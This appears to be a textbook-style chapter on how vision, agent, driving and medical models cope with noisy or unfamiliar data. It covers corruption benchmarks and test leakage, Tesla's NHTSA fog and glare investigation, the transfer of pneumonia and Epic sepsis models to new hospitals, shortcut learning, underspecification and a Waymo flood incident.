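Removing the test corruptions from training may not be enough to keep the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on overlaid copies of a picture, each shifted or rotated slightly. None of the training pictures contained motion blur, but the networks did much better than usual on motion-blurred pictures, because several overlaid, shifted copies look like a blur. Training with altered colours brought no such gain.

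Mintun and colleagues then built a second test from ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, with severities set so that an ordinary network found both tests about equally hard. If augmentation taught general robustness, it should have helped equally on both. These are average error rates for ResNet-50:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
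| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise added to square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |

AugMix kept 5.3 of the 8.9 points it had gained on the original test, while Patch Gaussian kept only 1.1 of 8.8. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between corruptions. AugMix cut the error on one kind of speckled noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 76.4%.

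Five other models, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent drop on the new test, so the new corruptions are probably not simply harder. AugMix therefore teaches some general robustness, but an ImageNet-C score alone overstates it. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. They warn that a driving system could do well on the standard corruptions but fail on an important one that looks different, such as glare.

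### ImageNet-C after web-scale training

The same problem now affects ImageNet-C as a whole. Developers train many recent vision models on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blur, noise and heavy JPEG compression are common. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, one of the largest such collections. A high score may therefore mean that a model has already seen similar damage.

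Scores on the test have risen and moved closer together. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large general-purpose vision model, reports the best ImageNet-C result among the models it compares. The models that Li and colleagues tested had average accuracies near or above 60%. But some models still handle everyday damage poorly. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP, an older model that links pictures with text, ranging from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under changes in brightness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary editing, such as compression and contrast changes, and found them generally not robust.

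Li and colleagues designed six distortions too strange to be common online, so that a classifier trained on web pictures would be unlikely to have seen them. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from unrelated pictures. The classifier chooses among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. Nineteen people took a version of the test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

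| | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| Best vision model (EVA) | 67.5% |
| Best human result on each distortion, averaged | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were general-purpose models from 2024, since replaced by newer ones, so their scores do not show what leading models can do in late 2026. The comparison with people also needs care, because the patches cover about 92% of the object at the highest intensity, and Li and colleagues suspect that models identify it partly from the remaining background. Water in the background may be good evidence of a boat, but a street looks much the same with or without a pedestrian, so the background would not help a car's camera detect one.

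Li and colleagues also trained one large model on the LAION-C distortions to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. A score can be this misleading when the test corruptions get into training, and they ask developers not to train on LAION-C for any other purpose.

### Wrong labels

Training labels can also be wrong. If a person labels a dog as a wolf, the network trains on a wrong answer even though the picture is clean. Wrong labels in a test set distort the score as well. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier appears to have a 3% error rate.

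*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares three models trained on chest X-rays with up to 40% of the labels deliberately corrupted. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a condition than to one without it. With clean labels, the model built on DINOv3 scored highest, at 90.3%. With 40% of the labels corrupted, it lost 12.4 points and came last, while a model pretrained on ImageNet lost only 5.6. A developer who compared the models on carefully labelled data could therefore pick the wrong one for a hospital whose records contain many mistakes.

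### A crop classifier that needs clean pictures

Designers can also try to keep noise away from the model. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a two-stage system for insuring small maize farms in Kenya, where farmers photograph their plots with smartphones. The first model separates photographs of healthy crops from those of damaged crops. The second model receives only the photographs of damaged crops and classifies the cause as drought or weeds.

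Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's "drought" answers that are right) with recall *R* (the share of drought pictures it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Hagbe and colleagues added random noise to the second model's pictures to imitate a poor camera sensor. The model's F1 score for drought fell from 0.893 to 0.570, while its score for weeds, which are four times as common in the data, fell only from 0.971 to 0.920. The average of the two scores fell from 0.932 to 0.745.

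When only the first model's pictures were noisy, the second model's scores did not change, and could not have, because it was still receiving clean pictures. No part of the system removes noise. The design depends on a server being able to supply the second model with a clean picture even if the first model, closer to the phone, works from a noisy one. When both models received noisy pictures, the drought score was 0.569, so the design no longer gave any protection.

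The assumption is doubtful for this kind of damage, because sensor noise arises inside the camera and there may be no clean version for the server to use. Removing the noise afterwards can also make classification worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard noise-removal program on the ImageNet-C pictures, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the program also removed fine detail from pictures with other kinds of damage.

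Under noise, the first model erred mainly by treating healthy crops as damaged, which is the less harmful mistake. It still caught about 98% of damaged crops but recognised only 21% of healthy ones, down from 45%. It sent the other healthy crops to the second model, which can answer only "drought" or "weeds" and so misdiagnoses all of them. Hagbe and colleagues accept these false alarms because an unnecessary review is a less serious error than refusing a farmer's valid claim. This fallback works only if the insurer has enough experts to review the extra cases.

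### Pop-ups and lost connections

Noise takes other forms when a model operates a computer. A computer-using agent looks at screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, so a mistake can change the screen it sees next. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies nine everyday disturbances to each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, an existing test of such agents, to produce 3,321 tasks. Five of them, such as pop-up windows or a new screen resolution, change what the agent sees. Two interrupt its work by imitating an accidental click or minimising a program. The last two, a lost network connection and a login request, can make the task impossible to continue.

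Sun and colleagues found that even minor disturbances could substantially reduce performance, and they examined the mistakes of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised for this work. It clicked on pop-ups that were not covering the button it needed. After an accidental click opened a menu, it switched to the menu and abandoned the file it was creating. With no network connection, it kept repeating actions that could not succeed. Image classifiers have no equivalent of this last error, a failure to detect that the task has become impossible and to stop.

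Their remedy combines data augmentation, in which the agent practises tasks in both clean and disturbed environments, with an "onlooker", a model that checks the environment before the agent starts and summarises what the agent has done so far. The practice disturbances come from the same set as the benchmark's, so Mintun and colleagues' objection about photographs applies here too. An agent that has learned to ignore these pop-ups may still fail when a program freezes. The onlooker could be more general, because checking whether an action had any effect does not require knowing in advance what might go wrong.

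## Faulty data on the road: Tesla's driver assistance in glare and fog

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software. It steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary roads, where a mistake can kill someone. The driver must supervise it at all times, which makes it Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation. In October 2024 the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. These conditions produce noisy inputs of the kind that ImageNet-C imitates.

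The agency's opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that Tesla had reported. In one of them, in November 2023, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an "engineering analysis", a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The new opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers more cars and more crashes:

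| | October 2024 (PE24031) | March 2026 (EA26002) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged fault | FSD's controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its vision is degraded and warn the driver |

The agency is also reviewing six more recent incidents that may be related.

### Seeing, and noticing that one cannot see

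Tesla's cars once used both cameras and radar. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone, and at the same time it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This software is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

In fog, FSD must therefore detect the road, cars and people ahead as well as it can. It must also detect when it can no longer do so, early enough for the driver to take over.

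Degraded camera data is hard to detect in fog because the camera still produces a valid image and reports no fault, even when the car ahead is faint or invisible. A detector that finds no car gives the same output as it would on an empty road.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. For the fatal crash, the public documents do not describe what FSD detected before the car hit the pedestrian.

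A late warning is of little use at speed. If a driver takes *t* seconds to react and the car then brakes at a constant rate *a*, the distance it needs to stop from speed *v* is:

$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) covers 44 metres in the 1.5 seconds an attentive driver takes to react. Firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 60 metres, so the car needs 104 metres to stop. The driver therefore needs a warning about a stationary obstacle at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it.

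If fog hides everything more than 60 metres away, no warning about a particular obstacle can come early enough. The car would have to slow to about 45 mph before any obstacle came into view. To do this, the software has to estimate how far the cameras can see, which is harder than deciding whether the image is good or bad.

The agency's questions give some idea of how Tesla's software makes that decision. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company dated 2 July 2026, asks about two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many training pictures each had, how many of those showed fog, glare or dust, and what threshold triggers the failsafe. These questions suggest that the components are trained classifiers. If so, they may miss kinds of fog or glare that their training pictures did not include.

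Drivers also have to notice the warning. According to the letter, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. The agency asks why Tesla made these changes and what tests it ran to see whether drivers still recognised the need to step in.

### Tesla's position

Tesla has said repeatedly that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to the Associated Press report *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024). On this view, the driver is the fallback. A driver can often see fog without being told, and one watching the road might have prevented some of these crashes.

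The weakness in this defence is that the driver can see the fog but not how it affects the software. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had failed in the conditions, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. In an earlier message, NHTSA (2025) had told Tesla that some of the company's communications implied that the car could operate safely without continuous monitoring.

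The July letter quotes fifteen public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who takes Musk's statement literally has no reason to watch more closely in fog.

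Tesla also says that it has improved the technology. It began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though this may mean only that the drivers would have had an earlier warning. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it was concerned about both the original and updated versions.

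According to NHTSA, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability on an earnings call in April 2025, which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software works from the raw brightness values the camera sensor records, before the usual processing turns them into a picture for people to view.

Using the sensor's raw values could help in glare. Suppose a sensor records brightness on a scale from 0 to 4,095, while an ordinary picture has only 256 levels. The simplest conversion merges every 16 sensor levels into one picture level. If a pale car has an average value of 3,505 and the glare around it 3,510, the raw values preserve the difference, but both become level 219 in the picture and the car disappears.

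But if the sun is bright enough to push both values to 4,095, the sensor records no difference between them, and software cannot restore it. Fog and dust are a separate problem because they scatter light before it reaches the lens. The claim is therefore plausible for moderate glare, doubtful for sun shining straight into the lens, and mostly irrelevant to thick fog. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results, and an assessment of whether photon counting would have helped in each crash.

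### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Krisher reports that nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors (lidar) to their cameras, and critics say that Tesla's cars lack the sensors they need. Physics supports the critics on fog, because radar passes through it with little loss. Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is much smaller than the wavelength of a car's radar, about 4 millimetres. They are many times larger than the wavelength of visible light, so they scatter it strongly. Lidar supplies its own light and works in the dark, but fog scatters that light too because its wavelength is close to that of visible light.

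A second kind of sensor can help with both duties. Radar may detect the car that the camera missed. Even if radar is too coarse to steer by, a strong echo where the camera shows empty road is evidence that one of the two is wrong, and software can treat the disagreement as a warning. A system with only cameras has to judge the quality of its images from the images themselves. Tesla's cars have several cameras, but fog affects all of them at once.

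The argument for using only cameras starts from the fact that people drive by sight, on roads whose signs, markings and signals are made to be seen. Cameras are cheap and record far more detail than radar does. Adding other sensors also adds errors. Ordinary automotive radar has trouble telling a stopped car from a metal sign or a bridge over the road, and when radar and camera readings conflict, the software needs a rule for which to use. A rule that always favors the radar makes the car brake for bridges, and one that always favors the camera loses any help the radar could give in fog.

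These difficulties are more a reason to use radar carefully than to leave it out. They also matter less for the crashes in which FSD missed a vehicle ahead, since automotive radar detects moving vehicles best. A pedestrian returns a much weaker echo, so radar would have been less certain to prevent the death in Arizona. The number of misses a second sensor prevents depends on how often both sensors fail together.

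Tesla may have studied this question itself. One of the papers it gave NHTSA was titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and in a July letter it asked for all related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments. The letter does not describe the paper's contents. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the company removed radar against the advice of its engineers, who warned that the environment could interfere with cameras.

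In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which each combination of sensors that FSD has used since 2020 can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also requests any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the change to cameras alone. Engineers could use those figures to compare Tesla's cars with and without radar in the same fog, which the crash reports do not allow.

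### Nine crashes and an unknown number of miles

The nine crashes show that ordinary glare, fog or dust can cause both the driving software and its warning system to fail in cars that people use every day. One such crash would be enough to contradict the claim that FSD can operate in all conditions. Because the failures were similar across all nine, a freak event is an unlikely explanation.

The nine crashes alone do not give a crash rate, which depends on how many miles Tesla's cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. Nine crashes in 9 million miles would be one per million miles, but nine in 900 million would be one per 100 million. Judging FSD's rate would also require the rate for human drivers in similar fog, since people crash more in fog too. With so few crashes, chance alone could change the rate substantially.

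The July letter will not fill this gap directly, because it asks for the miles driven each month since July 2024 by model and driving mode, but not by weather or visibility.

Investigators also cannot tell from the crashes how often the warning system works. Even if it gave a timely warning on 9,999 of every 10,000 stretches of road where FSD cannot see, they would still find a missing or late warning in nearly every crash they examined, because drivers who are warned in time seldom crash. A system that hardly ever worked could produce nine very similar reports. To tell these cases apart, NHTSA has asked for the number of correct warnings, false alarms and misses for each version of the failsafe.

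The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency lists no consumer complaints in the case, so the count rests on what Tesla and the press have reported. Senator Markey's office has also pointed out that Tesla receives no automatic report if a crash destroys the equipment that sends data from the car, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missed. In August 2025 the agency opened a separate inquiry into late crash reports, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

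In an earlier case, NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, in 2021 after 11 reports of collisions with parked emergency vehicles. Krisher reports that the agency had found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 14 deaths, by the time it closed the case in 2024. The final figure covers many more kinds of crash than the first, so the increase is not a basis for predicting how much the present count will rise.

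### Misses, false alarms and the case in December 2026

Like any detector, the warning system trades misses against false alarms, and drivers who get many needless alerts learn to ignore them. In its sixteenth request, NHTSA asks Tesla about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether misses rose as a result.

On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Needless braking was therefore the less dangerous of the two errors, at least at the rate it occurred in those cars. A much more sensitive system might brake needlessly often enough to change that.

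The letter made 24 requests and set a deadline of 12 August 2026, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the sixteenth request. The agency has not announced a recall or an end to the analysis. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027.

Much of the evidence may not become public. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers about reduced visibility confidential, arguing that they would help competitors. One response from the summer of 2025 has no public version, according to the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

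In November 2026 Tesla began giving early-access users version 15 of FSD. Tesla says this version chooses more appropriate speeds in bad weather and needs critical interventions from the driver 25 times less often than the previous one. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla has not said how many miles the previous version drove between such interventions, or under what conditions.

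## Unfamiliar conditions in medicine: diagnostic models moved to new hospitals

Data that is novel to a model can look ordinary to people. Chest X-rays from two hospitals show the same organs in much the same pose, but differences in scanners, image processing and patients can change a model's answers.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images kept out of training. They measured performance by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

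| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained on data from a single hospital each did worse at the other large hospital than at their own. Both also did worse in Indiana. Those drops could be due to chance, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate decline.

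The network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai produced the most misleading score. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set from the two hospitals, far above its AUC on either hospital's X-rays alone. Telling the hospitals apart was enough to raise the pooled score, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

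This network scored 0.815 in Indiana, the best result of the three, so the extra training data probably did no harm there. But an Indiana hospital that relied on the 0.931 figure would have expected much better performance.

Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each test set so that the model detected at least 95% of pneumonia cases. In Indiana, the combined network missed one of 39 cases but raised false alarms on about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia. It correctly cleared only 23% of the X-rays without pneumonia there, compared with 71% in the pooled test. Even this result required a threshold based on Indiana's own labels, which a hospital would not have on the first day of use.

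### Shortcuts

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Hiding the token would probably have made little difference, because in a typical NIH image 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

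Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored images with black and white reversed. The researchers learned of this only when they went through the images by hand.

A feature like the token is a *shortcut* when it predicts the label in the training hospital for reasons unrelated to disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

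Suppose hospital A has 1,000 X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, and a rule based on the lungs classifies 80% of the 1,000 correctly. Patients too ill to leave their beds are X-rayed with a portable scanner, which leaves a mark on the image. The mark appears on 90% of the pneumonia X-rays and 10% of the others. Hospital B also has 1,000 X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, but it uses the portable scanner for half of the pneumonia X-rays and half of the others.

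| Rule | Right at A | Right at B | Pneumonia cases missed at A | Pneumonia cases missed at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the lungs | 800 | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Judge by the scanner mark | 900 | 500 | 50 | 250 |

Training at hospital A favours the mark. If the two clues err independently, the mark is more likely to be right whenever they disagree, so even a network that uses both can't beat the mark's 90% accuracy there. A test on new patients from hospital A would also favour the mark.

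Zech and colleagues produced the same effect with real X-rays. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital, keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the two rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from these hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 at these hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

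Geirhos and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe the original pneumonia model as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the combined network did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's data, although differences between departments may partly explain this.

Testing a model at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the feature's link with the disease differs there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model could generalise well to other hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who have not yet been treated.

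### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, built a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

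In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults, with sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports.

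At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have needed to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them all. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning needed before real use. It said the threshold was low, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and suggested a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

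The last point is fair, but the argument about thresholds is weak. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but can only add to the 1,709 missed cases. It also leaves the AUROC of 0.63 unchanged, because AUROC depends on how the model ranks patients. Tuning could have raised it only by changing that ranking.

Singh gave a different explanation in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a less useful question.

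The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. An order is good evidence of sepsis because a doctor already suspects an infection. Like the chest tube, it works at many hospitals but gives little early warning. Part of the drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore came from a stricter test rather than from anything unusual about patients in Michigan.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROC in external tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

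Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the first version.

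The new model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues calculated the 60% without patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

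### Equal scores, different models

In the scanner example, the network learned to use the mark because it was more accurate than the lungs at hospital A. Suppose instead that a rule based on the mark and a rule based on the lungs are each right for 80% of hospital A's X-rays. Accuracy at hospital A then can't distinguish the two rules, however many patients the test includes. Which one the network learns may depend on the random numbers that set its parameters before training. At hospital B, the lung rule is still right 80% of the time, but the mark rule is right only 50% of the time.

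D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution but may behave differently elsewhere.

In one study, researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their scores were close together on the ordinary test but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two networks with nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera had clearly different calibration on the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that sample size alone was unlikely to explain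 the wider spread.

A second experiment used the records of 703,782 patients to predict kidney injury. Hospitals usually run routine blood tests in the morning and order extra ones for patients who worry them, so the timing of a test is a clue to the patient's condition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks with similar scores, then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by amounts that varied between networks. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values mostly changed their decisions about different patients.

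In a preliminary result, a network trained without the time of day did as well on the ordinary test as one trained with it. Designers who can identify a likely shortcut may therefore be able to remove it without reducing performance at the training hospital.

Underspecification also means that the result of an outside test applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same data, the new version may behave differently at the same hospital.

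### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Their rankings of the X-rays held up well. For one network, average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there were more accurate.

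The thresholds did not transfer between hospitals. At NIH the same network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), but at Stanford it detected one of 121, even though it still tended to score patients with edema above those without. For example, if sick patients score 0.6 and healthy ones 0.3 at one hospital, and 0.4 and 0.1 at another, the ranking is perfect at both, but a threshold of 0.5 misses every case at the second.

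Tuberculosis screening has the same weakness. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested four models that compare an X-ray with a written description of the disease. They chose thresholds that caught 95% of cases in one collection, then applied those thresholds to four sets of X-rays. The models still caught 95% of cases in only four of 16 trials. A conventionally trained network's AUROC fell from 0.999 on its home collection to 0.629 on each of two others.

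Large general-purpose models are trained on far more varied data, but altered inputs can still mislead them. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft took 40 diagnostic questions and replaced each picture with one that fitted a different answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new pictures may have been harder to interpret.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, but a more recent test found a related fault. *Trick-or-Treat* (Willauer, 2026) paired real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs of patients. When the photograph did not match the disease suggested by the X-ray, three leading models reported medically significant signs absent from the photograph in 45% to 57.5% of pairs. With the photographs alone, the rate was 25% to 37.5%. The X-ray apparently influenced what the models reported about the photograph.

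### Testing at the hospital that will use the model

Tests at outside hospitals exposed problems with both the pneumonia and sepsis models that ordinary tests had missed. The main difficulty with outside tests is getting enough labelled cases. To measure a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients with the disease. If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, that means labelling about 14,000 X-rays. A good result at one hospital is also weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next, since scores for the first version of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals.

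In a *silent trial*, the model scores current patients but staff do not see the results. When staff do see them, their response can change the data used to judge the model. Sepsis alerts, for example, may prompt doctors to order antibiotics and cultures. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, so the alerts could make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals began using the new version, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial also delays any benefit to patients when no model is yet in use.

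Local recalibration adjusts a model's scores or threshold using the hospital's own cases. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Emory's threshold would have missed more patients at Michigan. Changing a threshold takes little work once the cases are labeled, but it can't fix a model that ranks patients poorly by risk.

Retraining on local records might improve the ranking. All four health systems did this with Epic's second version, but Epic had also changed the type of model and how it was developed, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from local training. Retraining also requires staff who can evaluate models. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists for this, much as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

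Monitoring has to continue after release because scanners, patients and routines change. Some checks need no labels. For example, a hospital that often sees edema would probably notice if a model almost stopped reporting it. Tracking groups of patients separately can reveal a change that a hospital-wide average hides, as *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) argues.

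Individual errors are harder to detect. Many systems display a heatmap of the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the answer, in the hope that a doctor will notice when the model relies on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues measured how far these heatmaps concentrated on the chest, and found that adding this measure to the model's own confidence hardly improved the detection of errors. Confidence alone helped somewhat. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were wrong, and keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%. Someone must then review the other half, or the hospital will miss the true cases among them.

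Alerts also take up staff time. The second version of Epic's sepsis model produced 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, but most of the rest would still be false. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether this version reduced deaths.

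## Unfamiliar conditions on the road: Waymo's cars and flooded streets

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The cars are Level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation, so within a stated operating domain they must drive without relying on a human to take over.

On 20 April 2026 one of these cars, with no passengers, came to a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the water swept the car into a creek. No one was injured.

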